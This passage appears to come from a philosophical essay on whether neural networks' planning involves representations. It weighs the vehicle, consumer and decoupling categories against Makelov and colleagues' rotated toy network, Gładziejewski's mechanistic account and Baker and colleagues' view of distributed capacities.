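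The other response is that vehicle, consumer and decoupling are the wrong categories for such systems. The toy network gives this some support. Makelov and colleagues show that if we rotate the axes used to describe its hidden layer, the misleading direction takes the role of h₃, and the other two axes become the disconnected and dormant ones. The network performs the same computation under both descriptions, so nothing inside it determines which direction is the real vehicle. Wu and colleagues compare the network to computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways.

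Gładziejewski thinks explanations must describe a mechanism's real parts, so he can't dismiss this as a problem of description. On his view, a network with no part that works as a vehicle doesn't represent anything in that way. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a capacity depends on widely distributed activity, researchers may have to redefine "internal state" and "usability" in terms of how the whole system changes over time.

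Makelov and colleagues doubt that real networks are as ambiguous as their example, because rotating the axes in a real network would mix activations from separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the main pathway. Gładziejewski's account sketches functions and deliberately leaves out which structures perform them. He also doesn't treat his conditions as necessary, so a network whose vehicle and consumer overlap may still represent its surroundings.

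The second response seems right about some networks, particularly those in which no edit can change a predicted state without changing how the network chooses. For other networks, measuring horizon, novelty and use misses little that matters for planning. Even where these categories fail, a researcher can still ask whether the network computes different results for turning left and turning right, and whether its choice depends on that difference, because neither question requires prediction and choice to occupy different units.
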